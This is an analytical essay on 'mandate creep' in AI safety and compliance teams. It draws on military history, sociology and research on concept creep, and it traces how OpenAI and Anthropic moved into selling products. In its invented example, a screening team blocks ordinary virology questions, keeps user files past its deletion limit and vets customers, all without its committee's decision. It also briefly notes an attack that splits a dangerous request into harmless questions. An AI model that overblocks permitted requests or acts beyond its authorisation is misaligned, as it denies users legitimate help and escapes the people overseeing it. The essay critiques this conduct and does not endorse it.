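# Mandate creep: how narrow AI safety and compliance goals widen into broader organisational action

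## What counts as mandate creep?

Mandate creep is the gradual widening of a limited task without a decision by anyone entitled to widen it. A team, company or public body starts with a specific job, such as screening requests for dangerous content or complying with a regulation. Over months or years it takes on neighbouring jobs, each close to the last. Soldiers, sociologists and lawyers have all described versions of this, mostly under other names. It matters at companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) because a fairly small number of employees decide what very widely used models will and won't do, and much of their work is called "safety", a loosely defined term.

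Safety staff at an AI company work to reduce the harm its models could do. Before a release, they test whether a model could help a novice make a pathogen or break into a computer network. They also train models to refuse some requests, build filters that scan conversations and stop the dangerous ones, and look for people who misuse the product. Compliance staff keep the company within the law and its own rules. They track new legislation, keep records a regulator may demand, run internal audits and handle reports of violations. The two jobs overlap most where a company has put its safety promises in writing. A safety framework is a company's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them, such as tightening security or delaying a release. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework are examples.

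### Four parts of a mandate, and a test

A mandate is a task with a purpose, permitted means, limits, and a mandate-giver, the person or body entitled to change it. The mandate-giver may be the board for a department, or the legislature for a public agency. For an AI agent, a model that carries out a task over many steps with tools such as a browser, it is the user or the business that deployed the agent. Many mandates state only the purpose, and people have to infer the rest from budgets, job descriptions and habit.

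An activity is mandate creep if all of the following hold:

1. It exceeds the mandate, because it serves a different purpose, uses means that the mandate does not permit, or crosses a limit.
2. The people doing it got there by steps.
3. The mandate-giver did not decide it.

A case that lacks any one of these features is not mandate creep. A team that does ten times as much of what its mandate permits has grown, perhaps too much, but it is still acting within its mandate. An official who goes straight from a narrow task to a forbidden one has broken the rules, and colleagues will probably notice. If a board votes to enlarge a team's job, that is a mandate revision, even if it does so a little every year and even if the result is foolish.

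Most of the difficulty in applying the definition comes from two points. First, current work has to be compared with the mandate as the mandate-giver last set it. People inside an organisation rarely do this. They compare this month's work with last month's, and the difference is nearly always small. Second, a mandate-giver "decides" a change when it knows roughly what is changing and chooses it. A signature from a senior person who has no power over the mandate does not count.

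The test for mandate creep does not depend on motive or results. Creep can be well meant and do good, and it can happen with or without deliberate deception.

### An invented example

In this invented case, an AI company sets up a team of six under a mandate written by the board's risk committee. The purpose is to keep the company's chatbot from giving anyone real help towards making a biological weapon. The permitted means is a classifier, a small model that reads requests and answers and blocks those it scores as dangerous. The limits are that the chatbot must still answer ordinary biology questions and the team must delete all conversations after thirty days. Only the committee may change the mandate.

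In spring an outside tester gets a dangerous protocol out of the chatbot by splitting the request into a dozen harmless-looking questions about how viruses grow. The team responds by lowering the score at which the classifier blocks a request. Some students no longer get answers they should get. This is still within the mandate, since every filter makes mistakes and the committee chose to use one. A month later the team lowers the score again. In June it adds whole topics to a list the classifier always blocks, and by then the chatbot will not explain how influenza enters a cell.

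The team does not believe that the influenza question is dangerous, but blocks it because it cannot tell which questions belong to a dangerous series. It has therefore closed general virology, which the mandate required it to leave open. It did so through three changes of settings, and the committee heard about none of them. All three conditions hold. The same outcome would have been a revision if the team had proposed it in a two-page memo and the committee had approved it. The memo would have admitted that the team could not separate the dangerous series from coursework, estimated how many students would lose out, and proposed closing virology to users who had not shown where they work. The team needed to ask because the committee might have voted no.

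Blocking topics does not solve the original problem, though, because a patient person can spread the questions over several weeks. So the team starts keeping suspicious conversations past the thirty days, at first to debug the classifier. Then it sorts them by account, and later it adds a note to each account on what the person seems to be after. The team now has files on users, which break the deletion limit and were never mentioned in the mandate. The company's lawyers reviewed the stored conversations and found them lawful, and the team took that as permission. But lawyers can only tell the team what is legal. The committee controls the thirty-day limit, and to make the decision openly, it would have had to lift the limit for certain accounts and presumably also settle who may read the files and when the team must destroy them.

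In autumn, a salesman who is about to sign a biotechnology start-up asks the team whether it has any information on the firm, and he is grateful for what it gives him. By winter, the sales department waits for the team's view before it signs any customer in the life sciences. Here even the purpose has changed. The committee set the team up to control what the chatbot answers, and the team now also has a say in whom the company does business with. The team didn't seek this role, but gradually acquired it because the sales department found it convenient to ask for its view.

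Suppose the team's quarterly report to the committee contains the line "customer consultations: 14", and no member asks what it means. The committee has not approved the consultations, because its members do not know what the line refers to. If a member does ask, and the committee hears the answer and agrees to let the work go on, the consultations become part of the mandate from that day. The earlier months still count as creep, because the approval covers only what the team does next and cannot replace the scrutiny the committee would have given the idea when it was still easy to refuse.

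The objection to creep in a case like this is that nobody responsible had weighed the burdens on the students, the users with files and the start-up. This objection applies even if the team did its job throughout, as a sceptic could fairly say it did. Each step dealt with a real weakness left by the one before, and a committee that understood the problem might have approved every one.

### Mission creep, goal displacement and function creep

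The best-known related term is mission creep, which dates from 1993, when American newspapers began to use it about the intervention in Somalia. Its meaning has never been settled. *Mission Creep* (Beech, 1996), a study for the US Army's staff college, used it for operations that expand beyond the original mission into tasks that directly conflict with the intended outcome. In 2014, Barack Obama said mission creep is what happens when Americans start deciding that they have to do everything themselves, a definition that puzzled Hot Air (*Mission leap*, 2014). Neither definition depends on who decided to expand the mission, though that is the interesting question in the Somalia case.

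American troops entered Somalia at the end of 1992 to get food to starving people. According to an official history from the Joint Chiefs of Staff, their commanders refused to disarm the capital, Mogadishu, house by house, partly because that would have turned a humanitarian mission into a political and military one. A United Nations force with broader aims took over in May 1993. On 5 June the militia of the warlord Mohammed Farah Aideed killed twenty-four of its Pakistani soldiers. The next evening the Security Council authorised "all necessary measures" against those responsible, including arrest and trial. In August the US defence secretary approved sending a special operations force of 440 to catch Aideed. On 3 October one of its raids ended in a battle that killed eighteen Americans.

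The following May, according to Beech, President Clinton told parents of three of the dead that news of the raid had dumbfounded him because he thought the United States should have been seeking a diplomatic solution. Beech found this hard to accept because Clinton had ordered the deployment, the administration had backed the UN resolution, and the press had covered the earlier raids.

On the three-part test, Somalia is a less clear case of mandate creep than its reputation suggests. The hunt for Aideed went beyond feeding people, but the Security Council had openly revised the mandate by voting for his faction's leaders to face arrest. The creep, as far as there was any, happened in Washington. The Joint Chiefs of Staff history describes a committee of deputies, never meant to be a decision-making body, that produced "incremental adjustments" to the policy, some worded so subtly that the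 people below did not recognise them as changes. By late September 1993 the administration's spokesmen were saying that it had moved away from trying to capture Aideed, but the commanders in Somalia kept trying because they had received no new guidance.

People also use the phrase for wars that a government knowingly enlarged. *Mission Creep* (2025), an article on Military.com, applies it to the war against Islamic State. Obama presented the war in 2014 as a limited air campaign, but about 5,000 American troops were in Iraq by 2016. Sending more troops was a deliberate decision, so whether it counts as mandate creep depends on whether the president alone gave the mandate or Congress did too.

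Goal displacement is a different process, though it can look similar from outside. The sociologist Robert Merton described it in a 1940 essay, reprinted in *Social Theory and Social Structure* (1957). A bureaucracy needs its officials to behave reliably, so it trains them to feel strongly about following rules. To be safe, it makes that feeling stronger than the work requires. The officials' commitment then shifts from the purpose of the rules to the rules themselves, and following them becomes an end in itself.

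Merton's example is Bernt Balchen, the Norwegian pilot who flew Admiral Byrd over the South Pole. Balchen applied for American citizenship, which required five years' continuous residence. The naturalisation bureau held that he had broken his residence by going to Antarctica, although he went on a ship under the American flag, with an American expedition, to a base on land the United States had a claim to. The bureau explained that treating the base as American soil would have meant ruling on international questions outside its authority.

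The officials in Balchen's case did less than their purpose required because they scrupulously respected the limits of their office. The invented screening team, by contrast, stays focused on its goal but exceeds its limits in pursuing it. The two processes are therefore distinct, and trying to prevent creep by drilling staff in the exact limits of their authority could encourage the other problem, since Merton blamed such drilling for Balchen's treatment. The two can also occur together. If the screening team began to judge itself by the number of requests it blocked, raising that number would become its goal, and it could easily do so by blocking general virology requests.

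Bert-Jaap Koops, a Dutch legal scholar, noticed that hundreds of publications a year used the term "function creep" and that none had analysed it. His paper *The concept of function creep* (2021) defines it as "an imperceptibly transformative and therewith contestable change in a data-processing system's proper activity". Koops argued that function creep differs from ordinary innovation partly because people have not acknowledged the change as a transformation that needs discussing. The change is imperceptible in that it looks like more of the same, although it is a change of kind. Mandate creep is very similar, since people or agents also reach a new activity by steps without a decision. The main difference is that function creep changes how a data system is used, whereas mandate creep changes what people or agents do with a task. The screening team does both when it vets the company's customers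 using files it collected to catch split-up questions.

An essay from the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, objects that definitions like Koops's treat function creep as an exception arising from a system's technical properties. The essay argues that algorithmic systems normally take on new functions, and that people should expect this wherever anyone holds data. That prediction seems sound, since a classifier that can block one topic can block any topic once somebody edits a list. The objection is less damaging to the idea of mandate creep, which depends on what somebody authorised rather than on what a system is properly for, because a widening can be common without being authorised.

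Koops also pointed out that "function creep" is a pejorative that people use to demand a debate. People have also used "mission creep" to close debates. In 1995 NATO ordered commanders of the Bosnian peacekeeping force to avoid mission creep but did not define the term, and the American diplomat Richard Holbrooke complained that officers invoked it only to block other people's proposals. A test with three conditions has the advantage that people accused of mandate creep can answer it, for instance by producing minutes that show the board agreed.

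### Two hard cases

If the whole mandate is "keep our models safe", almost nothing exceeds it. Closing virology, keeping files and turning customers away can all pass as safety, so the first condition gives no clear answer. A US Army field manual, quoted in HeraldNet's *Mission creep's costs keep mounting*, lists the "well-meaning but erroneous interpretation of law or regulation" among the causes of mission creep. When a mandate is this vague, it is hard to show that any interpretation is erroneous.

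Sometimes the vagueness is deliberate. A board may want its staff to use judgement, in which case a broad reading is what it intended. At other times the mandate-giver has not worked out what it wants. General Colin Powell, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, told the American commander in Somalia neither to turn the UN operation into an American show nor to let it fail, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff history concludes that the two aims proved incompatible. Whatever the commander did would have exceeded one half of the instruction. The remaining evidence in such cases is indirect: what the mandate-giver budgeted for, what it said at the time, and whether it has turned down something similar. If that doesn't settle the question either, nobody can say whether the team's work is mandate creep, and whoever wrote the mandate is at least as much at fault as the team. A team that sees the ambiguity is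 in a much better position if it asks about it than if it keeps quiet.

An emergency raises a different difficulty, because the limit of the mandate may be clear. In its early days, the invented team is only allowed to block answers. Late on a Saturday, it sees one account collecting, piece by piece, what looks like a working recipe for a dangerous pathogen. The team immediately suspends the account and calls the police, though neither action is in its mandate and the committee doesn't meet until Tuesday.

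The team has exceeded its mandate without a decision from the mandate-giver, but it did so in a single step, so this is a breach rather than mandate creep, and most people would call it justified. The danger is that the team then goes further. The same field manual, as quoted by HeraldNet, warns that forces "inherently desire to do more than is required", especially when they see people suffering. Next month the team suspends an account on thinner evidence, and the month after that it calls the police about a student, each time with its previous action as a precedent. Saturday's action would have remained an exception if the team had reported to the committee on Sunday and treated the new power as lapsed until the committee voted.

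Getting a quick decision only partly solves the problem. The Security Council gave permission about a day after the ambush in Mogadishu, so nobody there acted without authority. The Joint Chiefs of Staff history still describes the resolution as "written in haste", and as a turning point that nobody recognised at the time.

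## How does the meaning of "safety" widen?

A team whose mandate is to "keep our models safe" can enlarge its job without anyone editing the mandate, by counting more things as unsafe. Suppose that in its first year it tests for advice that could get a user killed. In its second year it also tests for advice that could distress a user, and in its third for answers that are unfair to some group of people. The board sees the same mandate every year, so it has no change to approve or refuse. The staff may not notice a change either, since they have been working on safety, as they understood it, the whole time.

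### Milder cases and new kinds of case

In 2016 the psychologist Nick Haslam coined the term "concept creep" for the gradual widening of words for harm. A word creeps vertically when it comes to cover milder cases, and horizontally when it comes to cover new kinds of case. Bullying is a standard example. In the 1970s, psychologists used the word for aggression among children that was intentional, repeated and aimed at someone weaker. They later widened it vertically to include acts that were unintentional, happened only once, or targeted an equal, and horizontally to include bullying among adults at work, shunning, and intimidation online.

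The screening team in the invented case blocked the influenza question without believing it was dangerous, so its idea of danger had not widened. Concept creep would have been harder to detect, because the staff would have believed they were blocking exactly what the committee had told them to.

Fearnley and Habli (2025), in *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, argue that "safety" has crept in both directions since people began applying it to AI. They compare its use in AI with its earlier meaning in safety engineering, where a system is safe if it poses no unacceptable risk of harm. Risk combines the likelihood and severity of harm, and somebody has to judge what level is acceptable because zero risk is rarely possible. Harm means damage to human health, property or the environment. Engineers have traditionally taken damage to health to mean death, injury and severe psychological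 damage such as trauma.

They give two main examples of horizontal creep, systemic injustice and existential risk. A discussion paper for the British government's 2023 AI Safety Summit listed bias, unfairness and disruption to labour markets as societal harms, alongside misuse and loss of control. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, asked the government that year for an "expansive" definition of AI safety, and its own list ranged from self-driving car crashes to poor working conditions in the AI supply chain. Existential risk is the possibility that a very capable AI system escapes human control and causes extinction or an irreversible collapse. Their vertical example is mental wellbeing. Researchers have proposed that safety tests for chatbots cover offensive language and effects on users' emotional wellbeing, both of which fall well short of trauma.

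How far the meaning of "safety" has widened depends on which meaning is taken as the starting point. Extinction would be about the worst possible damage to human health, so an engineer could reply that safety always covered it, and that only the cause and the difficulty of estimating its likelihood are new. Fearnley and Habli count extinction as a new kind of harm partly because the worry extends to people losing their agency and their ability to shape the future. Someone who came to the field because of extinction risk would probably say that bias was the addition. Several groups with different concerns adopted the same word, so some of the apparent widening may come from separate concepts sharing a name. A team with a mandate has a simpler problem, at least in principle, because it can ask whoever gave the mandate what they meant.

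In their account, wider use of the word has helped people who manage risk look at more of what a system does to its users and to society, and see how one harm contributes to another. It may also improve safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. When "safety" can mean many things, whoever writes a safety case has to specify which harms it covers and for whom.

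The main problem they describe is conflict within the field. After the 2023 summit, the Oxford philosopher John Tasioulas complained that its declaration had stretched safety to include "pretty much all values under the sun". The journalist Reed Albergotti asked readers to imagine that the US agency responsible for physical safety at work also had to prevent discrimination and retain laid-off workers. Other researchers object to including existential risk and do not want to be associated with the movements that promote concern about it. A vague term also makes it easier for developers to present general improvements in a model's abilities as progress on safety, a practice known as "safetywashing".

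Fearnley and Habli decline to say whether the change is progress or regress. That is reasonable for a word, since nobody has authority over what it means. But a mandate raises the further question of whether the people who widened its meaning were entitled to do so, which their paper does not address.

### When clear cases become rare

They attribute the widening mainly to technology, since AI systems can do harm in ways older machines could not. But people also widen a category when nothing new has appeared. Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) showed this in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, with seven studies that varied only how often people saw clear examples.

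In the first study, 21 Harvard students each judged whether 1,000 coloured dots were "blue" or "not blue". The dots ranged from very purple to very blue, and each appeared for half a second. For one group, half the dots came from the blue half of the range throughout. For the other group, that share was 50% for the first 200 dots, then fell in stages to 6% by dot 351 and stayed there. The first group judged the last 200 dots as it had judged the first 200. By the end, the second group was calling dots blue that it had earlier called not blue.

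The effect persisted when the researchers told students that blue dots would become less common, and it was about as large when the share of blue dots dropped suddenly. In another version, the researchers told some students to judge a given dot the same way each time, and offered some of those a $10 bonus if they were among the five most consistent. Everyone who saw fewer blue dots still widened the category, though students offered the bonus did so less than those not given the instruction. When the researchers raised the share of blue dots from 6% to 50%, students narrowed the category.

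Two of the studies come closer to the work of a safety team. In one, 48 students judged 800 computer-generated faces as "threat" or "no threat". As the share of faces from the threatening half of the range fell from 50% to 6%, students began to see threats in faces they had previously judged "no threat". In the other, 84 students played members of an ethics board and approved or rejected 240 short research proposals, which a separate panel of about 360 people had already rated. For one group, the share of clearly unethical proposals fell from a third to about 4%. Those students became more likely to reject ambiguous proposals, such as one to give people a plant described as a remedy for itching when it causes itching.

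A successful safety team is in much the same position. As training removes a model's worst answers, reviewers may start to see the mildest remaining problems as serious. Levari and colleagues concluded that organisations working to reduce social problems may likewise fail to recognise their own success. Their experiments can't show how large the effect would be among staff who have written criteria, months of experience and colleagues to argue with.

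The effect depends partly on feedback. Airport screeners and other people who search for rare targets tend to make the opposite mistake and miss more of them as they become rarer. *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions* (Lyu, Levari and colleagues, 2021) found that feedback explains much of the difference. The study analysed 51 people who judged dots online under two conditions, with the share of blue dots falling from 50% to 10% in each. Without feedback, people called more dots blue, as in the original study, but when they were told after every dot whether they had been right, they called fewer dots blue. The researchers' explanation is that people without feedback notice only that they are saying "yes" less often, and compensate, while people with feedback notice that more of their mistakes are false alarms, and become stricter.

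The direction in which a real team drifts may therefore depend on which errors it hears about. An AI company's reviewers probably learn quickly when a dangerous answer gets through, because an outside tester or a journalist reports it. They are less likely to learn that a blocked user was only doing homework. This imbalance would encourage a team to widen what it counts as a safety problem, but that is an inference from laboratory work, and nobody has measured the effect in a safety team.

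Attempts to replicate the basic result have had mixed success. A 2025 conference abstract, *The effect of stimulus frequency and range on category differentiation*, reported two experiments that replicated the colour effect. In March 2026, Lukas Roeseler commented on *Prevalence-induced concept change*, a page where the open-science network FORRT collects requests for replications. He wrote, without giving figures, that he had reproduced the first dot study but that a student of his had failed to replicate it with online participants. In 2024 Clearer Thinking, a group that re-runs psychology experiments, repeated a later study in which women who saw more and more thin bodies became more likely to call other bodies overweight. It found no significant effect with 201 participants, compared with 419 in the original, and attributed this mostly to the design, which showed very few bodies in the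 range where judgements were likely to shift.

AI models now do much of the judging at AI companies, so it matters whether they drift in the same way. No one seems to have tested this directly on a large language model. Albrecht and Spektor, in *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change*, tested a very small neural network of an older type and found the opposite effect. When one category became rare, the network recognised only 61% of its members and put the rest in the common category. A system trained to make as few errors as possible would be expected to do this, and the result resembles that of the people who received feedback.

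Studies of larger models bear on the question only indirectly. Temkit (2026), in *AMEL*, asked 12 language models for yes-or-no verdicts on code, forum comments and meals, either in a fresh conversation or after a run of earlier verdicts. The earlier verdicts moved the probability of a "no" by about five percentage points on average, and had roughly twice the effect on items the model was unsure about. Five earlier verdicts had as much effect as fifty, so this looks more like a quick adjustment than a slow drift. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) found that most AI judges of safety kept most of their verdicts when given new information about the context. Ghorbanpour and Fraser (2025), in *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input*, found that a small model caught a smaller share of harmful sentences when a long text contained few of them. None of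 this suggests that an AI judge left alone will widen its category as people do, though the staff who write its instructions can still give it a wider one.

### The British and American institutes

Government remits are useful evidence because they are public and dated. Britain announced its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 to test advanced models and do research. Its founding document covered "future societal harms" as well as dangerous capabilities and loss of control. Fearnley and Habli report that these harms included bias and systemic discrimination, effects on democracy and on people's psychology, and a system's ability to manipulate or persuade.

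In February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the UK's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The government said the institute would focus on serious risks with security implications, such as the use of AI to develop chemical and biological weapons, carry out cyberattacks, and enable crimes including fraud and child sexual abuse. It would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The institute also gained a team on criminal misuse, run jointly with the Home Office. Its research programme still included persuasion, which the 2023 document had listed among the societal harms.

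The American institute also dates from November 2023, when the Commerce Department set it up within the National Institute of Standards and Technology after President Biden's executive order on AI. Its first tasks were to develop standards for testing models and authenticating AI-generated content, and to provide places where researchers could study emerging risks and known effects. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. That June, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and told it to focus on demonstrable risks to national security, such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons.

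The word "safety" was now gone from both names, but the American centre's remit had also grown in places. It was to look for hidden backdoors and "malign foreign influence" in AI systems from rival countries, and to oppose burdensome foreign regulation of American technology. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the administration asked the standards agency to remove misinformation and diversity from its guidance on AI risk, but it also asked the centre to test the political content of Chinese models' answers for agreement with Communist Party talking points. When the centre published an evaluation of the Chinese developer DeepSeek that September, it measured, among other things, how often the models repeated such narratives.

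These were mandate revisions because ministers and cabinet secretaries made and announced them. The same is true of the broad British remit of 2023, which listed societal harms. Any creep came earlier, in the debates where officials got their idea of safety.

Some critics of the broad remits complained that "safety" had become a cover for policing opinions. In Paris in February 2025, Vice-President JD Vance promised that American AI would not become a tool of censorship. Lutnick, announcing the new name, said that people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. The worry has some basis. Testing a model for biased outputs or for its influence on democracy requires somebody to decide which political statements are biased or misleading, and a company that trains its model on the results changes what millions of people read. But including these topics in a remit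 does not show that anybody at either institute policed opinions. Both institutes tested models and published research or guidance, and neither could order a company to change its model's answers.

The opposite complaint is that governments dropped real harms from their safety work. The Ada Lovelace Institute objected that Britain had cut bias from its AI institute's scope and so might fail to address harms it had promised to tackle. A hiring system that wrongly rejects qualified applicants hurts people today, whatever one thinks about extinction. Kyle said the government institute's work would not change, which is hard to reconcile with the announcement that it would not focus on bias, a topic in its founding document. Discrimination remained illegal and other public bodies could still investigate it, but they would struggle to replace a well-funded technical team with unusual access to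 new models.

### Would a fixed definition miss new harms?

The main defence of a wider meaning is that the systems have changed. Fearnley and Habli point out that engineers developed their idea of safety for systems such as nuclear plants, which have clear boundaries and well-understood ways of failing. A chatbot, unlike a reactor, can befriend a lonely teenager, who may come to depend on it emotionally. A safety team that considered only injury, property and pollution would ignore that dependence until somebody was physically hurt, and people would rightly blame the team.

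This is a good argument for changing the definition, particularly for new kinds of harm, but it does not show that the team may change it alone. If emotional dependence belongs in the mandate, the mandate-giver can add it and decide what the team may do about it, such as whether it may read private conversations to look for signs of dependence. A board that has to decide on those powers may want to give the team a narrower job than the team would choose.

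New technology is also a weaker explanation when people change their verdict on an old case. The purple dots in the experiments did not change colour. If reviewers reject an answer they would have passed a year ago, their standard has changed even though the answer is the same. They may be right to reject it because they have learned that such answers hurt people, but then they should be able to produce the evidence.

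Waiting for a decision delays the response to a harm, and the delay does the most damage when the harm spreads quickly and the mandate-giver meets rarely. A team whose mandate allows research can limit the damage by studying and reporting a suspected harm before it has permission to act on it. The British government changed its institute's list of topics with a single announcement, so revising a definition can be quick once the person entitled to do it wants the change.

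## How did safety arguments widen what AI companies do?

Organisations founded for safety came to build and sell some of the most powerful AI in the world, and at nearly every step somebody argued that the step would make AI safer. Some of those arguments were good. A wider definition of harm gives a safety team more to work on, but it doesn't explain this change. OpenAI started in 2015 as a non-profit research lab. Anthropic started in 2021, when a group of OpenAI employees left because, according to Futurism, they felt OpenAI had gone astray. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026) reported that each company had annual revenue of about $40 billion or more by the summer of 2026.

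### How a frame stretches

In sociology, a frame is a shared description of a problem that shapes what people think is wrong and what they think should be done about it. In *Frame Alignment Processes, Micromobilization, and Movement Participation*, Snow, Rochford and colleagues (1986) studied how social movements bring people's interests and beliefs into line with the movement's. One way is frame extension, in which a movement presents its concerns as including issues beyond its original aims that matter to potential recruits. For instance, a group that opposes a waste incinerator might start to talk about house prices because many of its neighbours care more about those than about smoke.

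*Framing and Social Movements* (Benford and Snow, 2000) reviewed later research and found that leaders don't always control this process. Market and political pressures led the American Federation of Labor to extend its frame. In the American labour movement of 1866 to 1886, members extended the frame themselves, which could destabilise the movement when leaders disliked the result. Extension also caused disputes within movements over ideological purity, efficiency and turf.

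An AI company also has to recruit engineers, investors and customers, most of whom want something besides safety. If building a powerful model counts as safety work, an engineer who wants to build and an investor who wants a return can both join without anyone giving up the original purpose. The split that produced Anthropic also looks much like a dispute over how strictly to keep to that purpose.

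The theory fits imperfectly, because sociologists treat frame extension as a deliberate strategy for winning people over. Staff at an AI company may have come to describe their work more broadly by talking to one another, and may sincerely believe that description. Describing the work more broadly also does not authorise anyone to do more, so it is not in itself mandate creep.

### From safety research to products

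The argument that took safety researchers into business has five premises. Advanced AI is coming, whoever builds it. The world will be safer if careful people are among the builders. Careful people will have influence only if they have the strongest models. Building those models takes a great deal of capital. Investors will supply that capital only to a company that sells products. The fullest public statement of the case is Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023), which argues at length for studying the strongest models but says little about capital or products.

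The belief that AI is coming anyway rests largely on scaling laws. In 2019 several of Anthropic's future founders showed that language models improve predictably as developers make them larger and train them on more data. Anthropic therefore expected rapid progress to continue, and it did. But scaling laws describe what happens if somebody pays for a larger model, not whether somebody else would have paid for it just as soon. The team that worked out the laws went on to lead the training of GPT-3, partly because of what it had found, so its members helped to bring about the progress they predicted. The belief is much better supported now than it was in 2015. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, counts at least twelve companies that have published policies on catastrophic risk, and if one of them stopped, the others could carry on.

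It is hard to show that the world is safer when careful people develop AI themselves. They may build better safeguards, and others may copy them. Reviewing its own record, Anthropic (2026) pointed to its classifiers for blocking help with chemical and biological weapons, and to the broadly similar safety frameworks that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted within months of its own. But another careful company is also another competitor, and competition gives every company a reason to hurry. Anthropic acknowledged in 2023 that safety-motivated research could speed up the release of dangerous technology. Founders are also poor judges of how careful they are. OpenAI's founders meant it to be the responsible lab, and Anthropic's founders left OpenAI to start a more responsible one, so the same premise has now produced two of the leading developers.

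The premise about the strongest models combines a claim about research with a claim about influence. Anthropic's case on research is strong. The worst dangers may appear only in systems close to human ability, some safety methods work only on large models, and researchers need to see how well methods work as models grow. Experiments on a model's training or internal workings also require control of the model itself, so paying for access to another company's model isn't enough. These reasons support having a large model, but they give much less support to having the largest one or selling it. Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and at first kept it for safety research.

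Some people have had considerable influence without a model of their own. Holden Karnofsky, who later joined Anthropic, recalls in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that he developed the idea of responsible scaling policies in 2023 with METR, a non-profit that tests other developers' models. The idea might have had little effect if no leading company had adopted it. California, New York and the European Union have since begun to require safety frameworks. Anthropic had also hoped that evidence from its own models would persuade governments to act against the larger dangers, but in February 2026 it wrote that discussion of safety had yet to gain meaningful traction at the federal level in the United States.

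The need for capital is the best supported premise. When OpenAI applied for charitable status in 2016, its assets included a $10 million loan from Sam Altman, now its chief executive, according to the Associated Press's *Documents show OpenAI's long journey from nonprofit to $157B valued company* (2024). According to The Conversation, Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019 and had invested more than $13 billion by 2024, and the Japanese conglomerate SoftBank completed a $41 billion investment at the end of 2025. Investments this large come with conditions. For example, the $6.6 billion that investors provided in late 2024 would have turned into debt unless OpenAI became a more conventional business.

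Such investors expect a return, and selling products is the obvious way to provide one. Governments or donors could pay instead, though nobody has yet offered a private lab tens of billions of dollars on those terms. This premise is weak mostly because people left it unstated. Under a forum posting of Anthropic's essay, *Anthropic core views on AI safety*, one reader asked why the company had released Claude, since doing so seemed only to feed an arms race, and added that if it needed the money for safety research it should say so. Anthropic had explained in the essay that it began releasing Claude once the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. This suggests a release would do little harm, but it doesn't explain why Anthropic wanted one.

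Someone who finds every premise likely should still be much less sure of the conclusion. If the five premises were independent and each had an 80% chance of being true, all of them would hold only about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). They aren't independent, so the figure is only an illustration. A worse problem is that this better-safe-than-sorry reasoning has no stopping point. If a company needs the strongest model to have influence, it has to build a stronger one whenever a competitor does, raise more money to pay for it, and sell more to satisfy its investors. Any limit has to come from outside the argument, such as from a charter, a board or a public promise.

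### OpenAI's changing mission

In December 2015, OpenAI's founders announced that the organisation would develop AI for the benefit of humanity, free from any need to make money. OpenAI's 2018 Charter went further, making its mission to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work, benefits everyone. OpenAI would try to build AGI itself and expected to need substantial resources. It believed it had to be at the cutting edge of AI's capabilities because advocacy on safety and policy would not be enough. But if a safety-conscious project with compatible values came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start helping.

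A year later OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary to raise money. It capped Microsoft's profit at 100 times the initial investment and gave Microsoft no seat on the non-profit's board. That board set OpenAI's mandate, and OpenAI announced both the Charter and the subsidiary publicly, so both look like mandate revisions. The founders' private statements to one another are a separate matter and later became the subject of litigation.

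The mission in OpenAI's tax filings changed more gradually. An American charity describes its mission every year to the tax authority, which can use the description to judge whether the charity still deserves its tax exemption. Willison (2026) compared the versions from 2016 to 2024 in *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement*.

| Tax year | OpenAI's wording |
|---|---|
| 2016 | Aims to advance "digital intelligence", "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return"; wants to help the world build safe AI and to share its plans openly |
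| 2018 | Drops the passage on openness and on working as part of a larger community |
| 2020 | Shortens "humanity as a whole" to "humanity" |
| 2021 | Replaces helping the world build safe AI with a goal to "develop and responsibly deploy" it |
| 2022 | Adds that the AI "safely" benefits humanity |
| 2024 | Cuts the statement to one sentence, without "safely" or the phrase about financial return |

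The 2021 edit to the filing did the most to widen OpenAI's stated purpose, which changed from helping other people build safe AI to building and releasing it. But OpenAI had publicly announced that aim in its Charter three years earlier, and it had been selling access to its models since 2020.

Most of the attention in 2026 went to the loss of the word "safely" from OpenAI's mission statement. *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026) quotes OpenAI's explanation that its words and approach had changed to serve the same goal of benefiting humanity. This explanation has some merit. The new sentence is essentially the mission from the 2018 Charter. Further down the same form, the *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax*, OpenAI describes its safety committee and its grants for safety research, and even repeats the old phrase about AI that "safely benefits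 humanity".

Alnoor Ebrahim, a scholar of non-profits at Tufts University who drew attention to the deletion, thinks it shows that OpenAI now puts profit ahead of the safety of its products, but one deleted word can't establish that. He makes a stronger argument that it will be hard to hold the organisation's boards accountable for safety if its mission doesn't mention it.

The phrase about financial return was still in OpenAI's *Form 990* (2024), the filing for 2023. Altman signed it in November 2024, five years after OpenAI had created a subsidiary to earn returns for investors. From outside, mandate creep tends to look like this kind of gap between the stated mandate and the work. Here it probably wasn't creep, because both the board and the public knew about the subsidiary. OpenAI later deleted the phrase, which made the filing more accurate.

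In October 2025 OpenAI completed a much larger change. The non-profit became the OpenAI Foundation, which holds about a quarter of the shares in a conventional for-profit company and appoints its directors. Investors' profits are no longer capped. OpenAI first reached agreement with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, so this was a very formal revision. However, Ebrahim notes that the agreement does not show whether California's attorney general knew OpenAI was about to remove safety from its mission statement. Altman signed the new filing on 17 November, a few weeks after the agreement.

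### OpenAI's safety teams

As its business grew, OpenAI broke up some of the teams it had created to study the dangers of AI. In 2023 it set up a Superalignment team to work on controlling AI systems much smarter than people, and promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. It dissolved the team in May 2024, after both of its leaders had left, and gave the work to other groups. The Conversation, citing the technology outlet Platformer, reports that OpenAI had also disbanded its Mission Alignment team by February 2026.

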